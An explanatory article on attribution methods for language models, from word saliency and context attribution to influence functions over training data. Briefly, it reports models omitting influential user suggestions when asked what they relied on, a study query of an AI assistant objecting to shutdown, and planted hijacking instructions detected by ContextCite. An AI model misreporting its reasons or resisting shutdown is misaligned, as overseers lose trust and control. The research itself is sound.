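All three models output 1, and with a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both give (0.5, 0.5) for each of them. Leave-one-out does distinguish the models, because removing either word lowers the output by 0 in the first, 1 in the second and 0.5 in the third. However, it would give a model that ignores both words the same scores as the first model, (0, 0).

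Negation is a more realistic case. Suppose a model gives "good" a logit of 1, "not good" a logit of −1 and "not" by itself a logit of 0. The Shapley values for "not good" are −1 for "not" and 0 for "good". These are correct as averages, since adding "good" raises the logit by 1 when "not" is absent and lowers it by 1 when "not" is present. But a heat map would leave "good" blank even though it changes the output in every context, and would colour "not" strongly even though it has no effect on its own. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address interactions between inputs. Some later methods score pairs or groups of words, but the number of groups grows very quickly with text length.

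Saliency scores also do not explain why a word matters. Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a network that predicts what type of answer a question calls for. The method highlighted "charles" in "did charles oakley play more minutes than robert parish?" as evidence for a yes/no answer. They regarded this as an undesirable correlation, and it probably is one, but the score does not show whether the network responds to this particular name, to first names in general or to a name in second position. Confirming each of these shortcuts would require a different challenge set.

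Finally, scores for single words are poorly suited to abstract artefacts, which could also include a review's length, the order of its sentences or the absence of any complaint. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of an image model that labels sepia-toned photographs as retro. LIME cannot explain this behaviour by pointing to patches of the picture. For the word-overlap rule, a saliency method might highlight the words the two sentences share, but the reader would still have to notice that what matters is the repetition.

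## How are explanations produced for models that generate text?

The saliency methods described so far explain one number, such as the logit for "positive". A generative model instead produces a response one token at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, usually tens of thousands of them, based on the prompt and the tokens generated so far. Each step is therefore a classification that any saliency method can explain. But people usually want to know why a chatbot gave a particular answer, which may run to hundreds of tokens.

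### Adding up scores over a response

A user can ask about a single token, about a statement (any unbroken stretch of the response) or about the whole response. If the response R consists of the tokens r_1 to r_n, its log-probability is a sum:

log p(R | prompt) = Σ_i log p(r_i | prompt, r_1, …, r_(i−1))

The log-probability of a passage is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the usual way to explain a passage is to score the prompt separately for each of those tokens and add up the scores. With leave-one-out and gradient times input, the total is exactly the score for the log-probability of the passage. This does not hold for gradient norms. If a prompt token has a gradient of 1 for one generated token and −1 for the next, the norms add up to 2, but the gradient of the summed log-probability is 0.

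A harder problem is that generated tokens become inputs to later steps, so leave-one-out can miss the influence of the prompt. Suppose the prompt is "Ann has 3 apples. She buys 2 more. How many does she have?" and the model responds "3 + 2 = 5. The answer is 5." To explain "The answer is 5" with leave-one-out, we delete "Ann has 3 apples" from the prompt and measure the probability of that answer again. The model can still copy the 5 from "3 + 2 = 5", so the probability may barely change, giving the deleted sentence a score close to zero. Yet without that sentence, the model probably would not have written "3 + 2 = 5" at all.

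This kind of deletion measures a direct effect, because it keeps the earlier part of the response fixed. Measuring the total effect requires letting the model write a new response to the shortened prompt. The new response will usually be worded differently, so someone has to judge whether the two answers match.

### Why this word and not another

Explaining even a single generated token is harder than explaining a sentiment label. GPT-2, a generative model from 2019, continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Yin and Neubig (2022) point out in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* that gradient times input usually puts most weight on the word just before the prediction, here "from". That word explains the "-ing" but not why the model predicts "barking" rather than "crying" or "walking". Predicting a word determines its part of speech, number, tense and meaning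 at once, and an ordinary saliency score combines the evidence for all of them.

Yin and Neubig instead explain why the model preferred a target word t to another word f, the foil. They replace the target's logit q_t in the usual formulas with the difference q_t − q_f. Contrastive gradient times input is then:

s_i = ∇_i (q_t − q_f) · x_i

The contrastive version of erasure, a form of leave-one-out that sets a token's embedding to zero, is:

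s_i = (q_t(x) − q_t(x without i)) − (q_f(x) − q_f(x without i))

The method marks "dog" as the word that favoured "barking" when the foil is "crying", and "stop" when the foil is "walking". The difference between two logits equals the log of the ratio of the two words' probabilities, so a word that raises every logit equally now scores zero.

Subject-verb agreement provides a numerical example of the effect. BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one point of grammar, pairs "A sketch of lights doesn't appear" with the ungrammatical "A sketch of lights don't appear". The verb has to agree with "sketch", although the plural "lights" is closer to the verb. The logits below are invented for illustration.

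| Erased word | Logit of "doesn't" | Logit of "don't" | Ordinary score | Contrastive score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 6.0 | 4.5 | | |
| "A" | 5.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "sketch" | 5.0 | 5.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| "of" | 5.5 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| "lights" | 4.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | −1.0 |

Ordinary erasure ranks "lights" first because a noun in that position makes any verb more likely. The contrastive score ranks "sketch" first and shows that "lights" made "doesn't" less likely relative to "don't". Without "sketch", this model would have given "don't" a higher probability than "doesn't".

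Yin and Neubig tested the idea on 12 of BLiMP's 67 sets of sentence pairs, using GPT-2 and a similar model, GPT-Neo. They wrote rules to find the word that determines which choice is grammatical, then checked how highly each method ranked it. Contrastive scores generally did better than ordinary ones, which did not always beat random scores. The advantage tended to grow with the distance between that word and the verb. The test measures plausibility as much as faithfulness. If GPT-2 had simply matched the verb to the nearest noun, a faithful explanation would have highlighted "lights" and scored badly.

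They also asked ten graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. The students were right 61.4% of the time with no explanation, 64.0% with gradient times input and 65.6% with its contrastive version. These gains are small, and when GPT-2 had chosen the wrong word, accuracy stayed between 47% and 52% in every condition. A contrastive explanation also depends on the user choosing a revealing word for comparison from a very large vocabulary.

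### Which sentences of the context mattered

Chatbots often answer from documents that a user or search tool has placed in the prompt. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) defines context attribution as the task of finding the parts of this context that led the model to generate a statement. The paper distinguishes this from the citations that many chatbots print, which are supposed to support a statement. If a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, the documents may not support what it wrote, but context attribution should still find the sentence it misread.

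ContextCite works like LIME, but with sentences in place of words. It makes many shortened copies of the context, in which each sentence has an even chance of being kept, and weights all copies equally. For each copy, it runs the model and records the probability p of the original statement, keeping the earlier part of the response fixed. It then converts each p to a logit, log(p / (1 − p)), and fits a linear formula whose coefficients are the sentences' scores.

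The fit uses LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large coefficients. It minimises

Σ_k (g_k − b − w · v_k)² + λ Σ_j |w_j|

where v_k lists which sentences are present in copy k, g_k is the logit, b is a constant and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pushes the coefficients of most unimportant sentences to exactly zero. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough to score 98 sentences, which ordinary regression could not do because it would have more unknowns than measurements. The shortcut relies on only a few sentences mattering. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found this to be typical in summarisation and question answering, but a statement that drew evenly on dozens of sentences would need more runs. When the context states a fact twice, ContextCite tends to give some credit to both sentences, as LIME does with redundant words.

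Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. They removed the top-scoring sentences and measured how far the statement's probability fell. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, gradient norms, attention weights and a measure of similarity in meaning. Attention weights came close for Llama-3-8B but did poorly for Phi-3-mini, so a good result on one model is weak evidence about another. They also planted instructions in the context that hijacked the response, and ContextCite ranked the planted text first in more than 95% of cases.

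Thirty-two runs per statement still take a lot of compute when the model is large and the context is long. *AttriBoT* (2024) combines several ways to approximate leave-one-out with less compute. These include computing the scores on a smaller model, scoring large blocks of context before the sentences inside them, and using the smaller model to discard unpromising sentences so that the large model has fewer to score. These shortcuts lose some accuracy, and the smaller the substitute model, the less its scores resemble those of the large model. Even a perfect approximation would miss the importance of repeated facts, as leave-one-out itself does.

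### Following influence through the model's own steps

When a model reasons in writing before it answers, much of the prompt's influence reaches the answer through the model's own earlier sentences, as in the apples example. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, call the usual procedure row attribution. For each generated token, it scores the prompt and the earlier generated tokens, then discards the scores of the generated tokens and sums those of the prompt. Their alternative, CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations), keeps the discarded scores and uses them to trace influence back to the prompt.

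CAGE can use almost any saliency method to score everything that precedes each generated token or sentence. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1. The results form a graph whose arrows run from earlier text to later text.

Suppose the sentence "3 + 2 = 5" gets half its influence from "Ann has 3 apples" and half from "She buys 2 more". Suppose "The answer is 5" gets 0.8 from "3 + 2 = 5", 0.2 from "She buys 2 more" and nothing directly from "Ann has 3 apples". Row attribution would credit only "She buys 2 more". CAGE multiplies the weights along each path and adds up the paths:

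- "Ann has 3 apples": 0 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4
- "She buys 2 more": 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6

If A is the matrix of direct weights, the total influence along paths of every length is:

Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

The series ends after finitely many terms because text cannot influence what came before it. CAGE explains several generated sentences at once by adding their rows of Y.

Walker and Ewetz present the graph as an abstraction, not as a description of the network's internal computation. Setting negative scores to zero hides any text that counted against the output. Rescaling the scores means that the prompt always receives a total of 1 for each generated sentence, even if the model would have written that sentence from memory whatever the prompt contained. ContextCite could return scores near zero in such a case.

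One evaluation compared CAGE with row attribution on four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using five underlying saliency methods. One test used arithmetic word problems with irrelevant sentences inserted. It measured coverage, the fraction of necessary sentences that received between 50% and 150% of an equal share of the credit. CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average gain of 40% and a maximum of 134%. These gains started from low coverage, however, and CAGE's highest average was 0.635. The measure also rewards spreading credit evenly over the necessary sentences, though the model may not have relied on them equally.

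The abstract calls the 40% a gain in faithfulness, but the separate faithfulness tests showed smaller improvements. These tests deleted prompt sentences in order of their scores and tracked the probability of the original output. CAGE did better in all 80 comparisons reported in the main text, by an average of 16% on the word problems and 11% on two other datasets. The study did not compare CAGE with ContextCite. CAGE also has to score every generated step leading up to the answer, which adds computation for long chains of reasoning.

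### A single backward pass

Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, take a different approach to cost. Their method, LTP, explains the logit of one generated token with one forward and one backward pass. The last layer of a language model computes a token's logit as the dot product of an internal state and a fixed vector for that token. LTP starts from this vector and works down through the network. At each layer it estimates which vector, applied one layer lower, would have the same effect on the logit. At the bottom, every input token i has its own vector t_i, and the score is:

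s_i = x_i · t_i

The formula is gradient times input with t_i in place of the gradient. To compute t_i, LTP separates the routes that carry content from those that control where content goes, such as the calculation of which tokens receive attention. By default, it weights the two kinds of route equally. For the network's gates, it uses the ratio of output to input instead of the local slope, much as DeepLIFT does to handle saturation.

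The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each method, Jantsch and colleagues blanked out either the top-scoring tokens or all the others, and measured the probability of the correct next token. The numbers summarise the difference between the two conditions, so higher is better. Known 1000 contains factual sentences to complete, and SQuAD v2.0 contains questions with a supporting paragraph.

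| Method | Known 1000 | SQuAD v2.0 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Gradient times input | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Attention, averaged over the network | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| LTP | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

Gradient times input was hardly better than random on two of the three datasets. LTP's lead was largest on IMDB, where the evidence is spread over a whole review. Its lead was small on SQuAD, where the answer is in one place and average attention did nearly as well. LTP took 129 seconds on SQuAD, compared with about 5,400 for a method that passes each component forward separately. The results table does not include AttnLRP, although LTP borrows part of AttnLRP's treatment of attention.

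LTP explains logits, so it misses text that makes a word more probable only by lowering the logits of other words. Its scores are also incomplete, because its approximation of attention loses some of the total. It explains one token at a time, so a longer answer needs a rule for combining scores across tokens, such as a sum or CAGE's graph.

### Models behind an interface

Many of the most capable models are available only through a company's interface, which returns text and sometimes probabilities. LTP and gradient methods cannot run on these models. ContextCite needs no gradients, but it needs the probability of a fixed response under each shortened context, which an interface that returns only newly generated text does not provide.

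Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, propose a method that works from text alone. They collect many prompts and responses from the closed model and train a much smaller network on them. The network gives each prompt-response pair a number called an energy, which should be low for genuine pairs. For contrast, they also train it on responses by people or other models, and on mismatched fragments of prompts and responses.

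They then train a third network, the interpreter, to select the prompt sentences behind a chosen part of the response. If x̃ is the selected part of the prompt x, y_T is the part of the response to explain and m is the list of selection weights, the interpreter minimises

E(x̃, y_T) − E(x − x̃, y_T) + λ Σ_j |m_j|

The interpreter should select a short set of sentences that fit the output well, and the remaining sentences should fit it badly. Once trained, the interpreter doesn't need to query the closed model again, but each new model requires a separate training run.

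Rezaee and colleagues describe the method as observational and not causal, so the evidence it provides is weaker. The interpreter learns which prompt sentences tend to go with which outputs, and it could select a sentence that matches the output's topic even if the closed model would have written the same thing without it. An optional training step adds some evidence from intervention by sending shortened prompts to the closed model and learning from its new responses.

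| Method | Output it explains | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive gradients | One token against a foil | Weights and gradients |
| Contrastive leave-one-out, deleting words from the text | One token against a foil | Probabilities of both tokens |
| ContextCite | A statement or a whole response | Probability of a fixed response |
| CAGE | Any part of a response | Whatever the underlying saliency method needs |
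| LTP | One token | Weights and internal activations |
| Energy-based interpreter | Chosen sentences of a response | Text of many responses, for training |

### Asking the model what it relied on

A user can ask any chatbot, open or closed, which information it used to produce an answer. The reply is also generated text, and it is not guaranteed to be faithful.

One way to check a model's explanation of its own answer is to compare the internal states that influence each. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, did this with activation patching. They ran a model on a question and on an altered version that calls for a different answer. They then copied internal states from the first run into the second, one at a time, and recorded how far each copy restored the original output. This gave one map of influential states for the answer and another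 for the explanation, averaged over its tokens, and they measured faithfulness as the similarity between the two maps. Models trained to follow instructions tended to score higher than models with only basic pretraining. On a set of common-sense questions, for example, a 9-billion-parameter model scored 39 out of 100 with instruction training and 18 without. But the score doesn't depend on what the explanation says, so a false explanation could score well if it relied on the same parts of the question as the answer did.

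*Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) checks the content directly by removing the information and letting the model answer again. This measures a total effect and needs only text. In the main experiments, a user adds a suggestion to a factual question: "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure." The model answers once with the suggestion and four times without it. The suggestion counts as influential if the model answers X with it and at most once without it. It counts as non-influential if the model does not answer X despite the suggestion, or answers X at least three times without it. The researchers leave out cases where exactly two of the four answers without the suggestion are X.

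They told each model to end its response with a line naming any supplied information that its answer depended on, or "none". A model can then err by omitting a suggestion that influenced its answer or by crediting one that didn't. Balanced accuracy is 1 minus the average of the two error rates, so a model that always writes "none" scores 0.50. The table shows some of the results on 1,708 questions, including those for two open models before and after the training described below.

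| Model | Omissions (%) | False attributions (%) | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 45 | 23 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 69 | 7 | 0.62 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 83 | 4 | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90 | 2 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 29 | 65 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 94 | 1 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 32 | 10 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 44 | 19 | 0.69 |
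| Qwen3-14B, trained | 26 | 12 | 0.81 |

Nine of the eleven frontier models omitted between 69% and 99% of influential suggestions. The other two, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5 mini, omitted fewer but made many more false attributions. Suggestions rarely influenced the frontier models, so the omission rates are based on 126 to 396 cases per model. Performance also varied with the kind of information. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.53 on user suggestions but 0.96 when the suggested answer appeared as an answer key in the system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a chatbot before the conversation starts.

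The training method, CREDIT, fine-tunes a model on its own responses with only the last line changed. The new line names the information as an influence if the removal test found it influential, and otherwise reads "none". Zhou and colleagues applied the method, which requires access to the weights, to four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. On a smaller test set, Qwen3-8B's omissions fell from 100% to 14%, while false attributions rose from 1% to 14%. A control model trained on shuffled labels stayed at chance, so learning the format of the line was not enough. When Qwen3-8B was instead trained to acknowledge the suggestion in its reasoning, balanced accuracy was 0.74 in the reasoning but only 0.50 in the final answer, the part that users see.

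Much of this improvement could come from attributing the answer to the suggestion whenever the two agree. This rule scores between 0.76 and 0.89, because models rarely give a wrong suggested answer unless the suggestion influenced them. The harder test uses only answers that agree with the suggestion, where the rule does no better than chance. On this test, training raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.49 to 0.77 and Qwen3-14B's from 0.68 to 0.82. The trained models had therefore learned something about whether an answer depends on the suggestion, beyond whether the two agree.

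The skill transferred only partly to other kinds of information. For Qwen3-8B, balanced accuracy rose from 0.51 to 0.75 on answers hidden in a question's metadata, which the training had not covered, but barely changed for notes in the system prompt. Training only on user suggestions made the model worse at crediting search tool results, lowering balanced accuracy from 0.72 to 0.53. CREDIT also barely reduced the influence of suggestions on answers. A wrong suggestion turned a correct answer into a wrong one in 19% of cases before training and 18% after.

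Like leave-one-out, the removal test can miss a document that the model used. If a model already knows the answer and a document confirms it, removing the document does not change the answer, and the correct last line is "none". Zhou and colleagues accept this because they aim to tell users whether the model would have given the answer anyway, but "none" does not establish that the model ignored the document.

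## How is a prediction traced back to training examples?

If a model gives the same answer with and without a document in its prompt, the answer probably comes from something it learned in training. Instance attribution is the search for the training examples responsible. The direct way is to apply leave-one-out to the training set, which means removing one example, retraining the model and measuring how the prediction changes. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) describes the effect of removal as the gold-standard definition of influence. But testing every example in a training set of 10,000 would require 10,000 extra training runs, so most methods estimate the effect from a single trained model.

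### Deriving the influence function

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a technique from robust statistics for this purpose. Suppose training chooses the parameters θ̂ that minimise the average loss over n examples:

R(θ) = (1/n) Σ_i L(z_i, θ)

The loss L(z_i, θ) is high when the model gives the correct label of example z_i a low probability. The derivation starts by giving one example z a little extra weight ε. The best parameters, θ̂_ε, now minimise

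R(θ) + ε L(z, θ)

Each example has a weight of 1/n in the average, so setting ε = −1/n removes z altogether.

The gradient is zero at a minimum, which gives:

∇R(θ̂_ε) + ε ∇L(z, θ̂_ε) = 0

Let Δ be the change in the parameters, θ̂_ε − θ̂. If Δ is small, ∇R at the new parameters is roughly ∇R at the old ones, which is zero, plus HΔ. Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R, which describes how the loss curves around θ̂. Ignoring terms smaller than ε leaves HΔ + ε ∇L(z, θ̂) ≈ 0, so:

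Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

With ε = −1/n, removing z changes the parameters by about (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂). Multiplying this by the gradient of the loss on a test example gives the influence of z on that example:

change in test loss ≈ (1/n) ∇L(z_test, θ̂) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

A positive score means that the test loss would rise without the training example z, so z helped. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020) compute the test loss for the label the model predicted, even if it was wrong. A positive score then means that z supported the prediction.

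The gradient ∇L(z, θ̂) measures how the loss on training example z changes as the parameters change. In logistic regression, its size is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to z's label. An example with p = 0.5 therefore has a gradient 50 times as large as an otherwise identical example with p = 0.99. This is why outliers and mislabelled examples often have high influence.

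The inverse Hessian accounts for what Koh and Liang call the resistance of the other training examples. Consider a linear model with squared loss and one weight per word, trained on texts of one word each. The curvature for a word's weight is then the share of texts that contain the word. If one word appears in 1% of texts and another in half of them, a gradient of the same size moves the rare word's weight 50 times as far, because fewer other examples constrain it.

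### A three-number example

Suppose the training data are the numbers 0, 0 and 6, and the model is a single number θ with the loss L(z, θ) = ½(z − θ)². The mean, 2, minimises the average loss. At θ = 2, the gradient for the 6 is 2 − 6 = −4, and the Hessian H is 1. The influence function therefore predicts that removing the 6 will change the estimate by −4/3. The actual change is −2, because the mean of the remaining numbers is 0.

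The prediction is too small because it keeps the curvature fixed. Removing the 6 also removes the 6's share of the curvature, so the two remaining examples offer less resistance than the formula assumes. For the mean of any dataset, the predicted and actual changes are:

predicted: (θ̂ − z)/n  actual: (θ̂ − z)/(n − 1)

The prediction is therefore (n − 1)/n of the actual change, or 67% with three numbers, 90% with ten and 99.99% with 10,000. Every prediction is too small by the same factor, so ranking the examples by predicted change still gives the right order.

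Estimating the change in test loss adds a second approximation. For a test value of 5, the loss at θ = 2 is 4.5 and its gradient is −3, so the predicted change from removing the 6 is (−3) × (−4/3) = 4. The actual loss at θ = 0 is 12.5, a rise of 8. Removing one of the zeros gives a predicted change of −2 and an actual change of −2.5. The influence function correctly indicates that the 6 helps and the zeros hurt, but it understates the effect of the 6 by half.

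### Assumptions that neural networks break

The derivation assumes that the average loss is strictly convex, shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, and that training has reached that point. Neural networks break both assumptions. Their loss has many minima, and the one that training approaches depends on the initial parameters and the order of the data. Developers often stop training early. The Hessian may then have directions with zero or negative curvature, so H⁻¹ does not exist or gives misleading results. The usual remedy is damping, which replaces H with H + λI for some small number λ. This has the same effect as penalising movement away from the current parameters.

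Koh and Liang compared their estimates with the results of retraining. The two matched closely for logistic regression on images of handwritten digits. For a small image network that had not converged, the correlation was 0.86 over the 100 most influential examples. This is encouraging, but the network had only 2,616 parameters, and retraining started from the trained parameters instead of a fresh initialisation, which favours the method.

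Later studies found much poorer matches. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the discrepancy into five parts:

- The influence function describes changes near the trained parameters, while retraining from scratch may end up at another minimum.
- Damping keeps the parameters close to where they are.
- The network has not converged, so retraining also changes it simply by training for longer.
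- The formula treats a curved response as a straight line.
- The computer only approximates H⁻¹.

The first three accounted for most of the mismatch on every task tested. For most networks, the last two were at least ten times smaller.

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) rather than the effect of retraining without an example. The PBRF is how the trained model would change if it no longer fit one example but its predictions stayed close to the current ones. In some ways this is a better target, because an influence score should not include the effect of extra training time. It may be enough for finding mislabelled examples. But a good match to the PBRF does not show whether deleting some data and retraining would remove a shortcut, which a developer may need to know.

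Retraining is also random, so the same data can produce different models. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) studies MAGIC, which avoids this problem by fixing the initial parameters and the order of the data. MAGIC then differentiates through the whole training run to compute the exact influence function for that run. This requires a smooth training process, and the validity of the scores depended on the training recipe. Even an exact influence function is a linear prediction, so the paper checks it by retraining on altered data.

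### Cheaper scores

The Hessian has one entry for every pair of parameters. For BERT, it would take up about 12 petabytes, according to *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP* (Pezeshkpour, Wallace and colleagues, 2021). Koh and Liang avoid storing it by approximating the product H⁻¹ ∇L(z_test, θ̂) step by step, using the Hessians of randomly chosen training examples. They do this only once per test example, because the same result can be multiplied by the gradient of every training example. Even with eight of BERT's twelve layers fixed and only 10,000 training examples, Han and colleagues still needed about 10 minutes per test input.

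Several scores that take less compute drop the Hessian, the size of the gradients or both. Let g_t be the gradient for the test example and g_i the gradient for a training example. Suppose a model has two parameters, with curvatures 0.5 and 0.01, and g_t = (1, 1). Training example A has gradient (1, 2), and training example B, which the model fits badly, has gradient (10, 0).

| Method | Score | A | B |
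|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function, without the factor 1/n | g_t · H⁻¹g_i | 202 | 20 |
| Gradient dot product | g_t · g_i | 3 | 10 |
| Gradient cosine | cos(g_t, g_i) | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Relative influence (RIF) | cos(H^(−1/2)g_t, H^(−1/2)g_i) | 1.00 | 0.14 |

The gradient dot product ranks B first because B's gradient is large. The influence function ranks A first because A affects the second parameter, which the other training examples barely constrain. In practice, influence functions can also favour large gradients. Pezeshkpour and colleagues found that the same high-loss examples tended to top the rankings across test examples. The cosine and RIF divide by the size of the gradients, which produces more varied rankings.

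TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues proposed in 2020, follows training as it happened. A training step on z_i moves the parameters by −η g_i, where η is the learning rate, and so lowers the test loss by about η g_t · g_i. TracIn adds up this quantity over checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training:

s_i = Σ_c η_c · g_t(θ_c) · g_i(θ_c)

It doesn't need a Hessian or a model trained to convergence, but it does need checkpoints saved during training, which the model's developers may not have kept or released.

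Representer points rely on the last layer of the network. Let f_i be the model's internal representation of training example i just before that layer. If training has fully minimised the loss with an L2 penalty on the last layer's weights, the logit for a test example is exactly a sum over the training set:

logit = Σ_i α_i (f_i · f_t), where α_i = −(1/2λn) · ∂L_i/∂logit_i

Here λ is the strength of the penalty. A training example scores highly if it resembles the test example and the model has not fitted it perfectly. The scores divide the logit among training examples, much as Integrated Gradients divides it among words, but they do not directly predict the effect of removing an example.

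An even simpler nearest-neighbour method ranks training examples by the similarity of f_i to f_t, measured by dot product, cosine or distance. The representations come from the trained model, so the scores reflect which examples the model encodes similarly, but the formula does not include the training process. Pezeshkpour and colleagues acknowledge that similarity is not guaranteed to reflect influence.

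Datamodels go back to actual retraining. They are built by training many models on random subsets of the data, recording each model's output on the test example, and fitting a linear formula that predicts the output from which training examples were present. The coefficients are the influence scores. LIME similarly fits a linear formula to predict the output from which words are present. Because datamodels need many training runs, TRAK (Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel) approximates them. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, TRAK treats the trained network as a linear model near its current parameters and compresses the gradients with random projection. It then averages the scores over a few trained models to reduce the effect of randomness in training.

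### Removing the top examples and retraining

Han and colleagues tested influence functions on BERT with 50 film reviews from SST-2 and 30 sentence pairs from HANS. For each review or pair, they removed 10% of the 10,000 training examples, retrained the model and measured how much its confidence in the original prediction changed. The table shows averages over five random seeds, in percentage points.

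| Training examples removed | Sentiment | NLI |
|---|---|---|
| Most positively influential | −6.0 | −11.6 |
| Most negatively influential | +0.2 | +2.0 |
| Influence closest to zero | −1.3 | +1.0 |
| Random | −1.7 | +0.1 |

The most positively influential examples clearly mattered more than random ones, although on sentiment a random 10% accounts for 1.7 of the 6.0 points. The test removes 1,000 examples at once, so it supports the top tenth of the ranking only as a group. It doesn't show whether the first example mattered more than the five-hundredth, which is a problem because a user will probably read only the first few.

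It also doesn't show whether a simpler method would have done as well. Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested this by removing the top 50 or 500 training examples for each of 50 test inputs. All the methods used only BERT's last layer. The numbers are average changes in the probability of the originally predicted label, in percentage points.

| Method | SST-2, 50 removed | SST-2, 500 removed | MNLI, 50 removed | MNLI, 500 removed |
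|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −2.8 | −2.1 | −3.9 | −2.9 |
| Nearest neighbours, distance | −2.8 | −54.0 | −10.2 | −26.6 |
| Nearest neighbours, cosine | −7.2 | −43.0 | −8.8 | −30.6 |
| Nearest neighbours, dot product | −5.9 | −51.3 | −10.6 | −27.3 |
| Influence function | −5.4 | −52.6 | −4.2 | −40.7 |
| Representer points | −11.4 | −49.0 | −0.2 | −23.0 |
| RIF | −7.1 | −53.7 | −6.8 | −34.7 |
| Gradient dot product | −5.8 | −51.6 | −2.2 | −44.6 |
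| Gradient cosine | −8.2 | −52.8 | −3.0 | −27.9 |

Nearest neighbours are competitive, but the result depends on how many examples are removed. On MNLI, all three neighbour methods beat the influence function when 50 examples were removed, and the influence function was barely distinguishable from random removal, but with 500 removed, the influence function and the gradient dot product were well ahead. On SST-2, most methods were close together. The gradient dot product did about as well as the influence function, so the Hessian seems to have added little here, though it might matter more when a method covers the whole network.

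The methods differ much more in running time. Computing influence over BERT's top five layers took about 5 minutes per test example, compared with less than 0.01 seconds for the last layer alone and less than 0.0001 seconds for similarity. For the 1,821 test examples in SST-2, that adds up to about six days for the top five layers and less than 0.2 seconds for similarity.

### Scaling to large language models

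Applying influence functions to a large language model requires approximating an enormous Hessian and computing gradients for a very large number of training texts. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) did this for models with up to 52 billion parameters, compared with at most 300 million in earlier work.

EK-FAC approximates the Hessian separately for each layer. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the Hessian has 10¹² entries. EK-FAC approximates this part using two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices, one computed from the layer's inputs and one from the gradients at its outputs, and then corrects the scale. Working with the two small matrices takes far less computation than inverting the full one.

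To reduce the number of gradients they had to compute, Grosse and colleagues used TF-IDF, a word-matching search, to pick out training texts likely to be influential. This risks missing influential texts that share few words with the query, so they also used query batching, which computes each training gradient once and compares it with dozens of queries. Even so, they could search only a fraction of the training data, and they left out the parameters of the attention layers. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) suggests that leaving out attention moderately reduces accuracy. In a very small language model, it lowered EK-FAC's accuracy score from 0.61 to 0.52.

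One query was a response in which an AI assistant objects to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top 20 training texts shared short phrases with the response, such as "continue existing", but had little to do with its meaning. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top texts included a scene from a novel in which a ship's computer pleads with its crew to stay, and a story about a man close to death in the desert. Influence was usually spread over many texts, which is evidence against the model repeating a few memorised passages. Influence also fell almost to zero when a training text had the key phrases in the opposite order from the query.

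These findings depend on the accuracy of the influence scores. Grosse and colleagues checked EK-FAC against the PBRF and found it about as accurate as slower methods, but they did not test how well the PBRF reflects training itself. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) reports that several studies have since found that influence estimates correspond only weakly to the effects of filtering or reweighting a language model's training data.

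### Tests with a known source

Retraining a large model repeatedly takes too much computation, so many researchers instead test whether a method can find the training texts from which the model learned a particular fact. They usually compare the method with BM25, a search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. BM25 doesn't use the model at all, yet it has beaten influence methods in several of these tests.

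*DATE-LM* (2025) attributes those results to shared wording. In its tests, attribution methods outperformed BM25 when facts in the training data were consistently corrupted so that matching words no longer identified the source.

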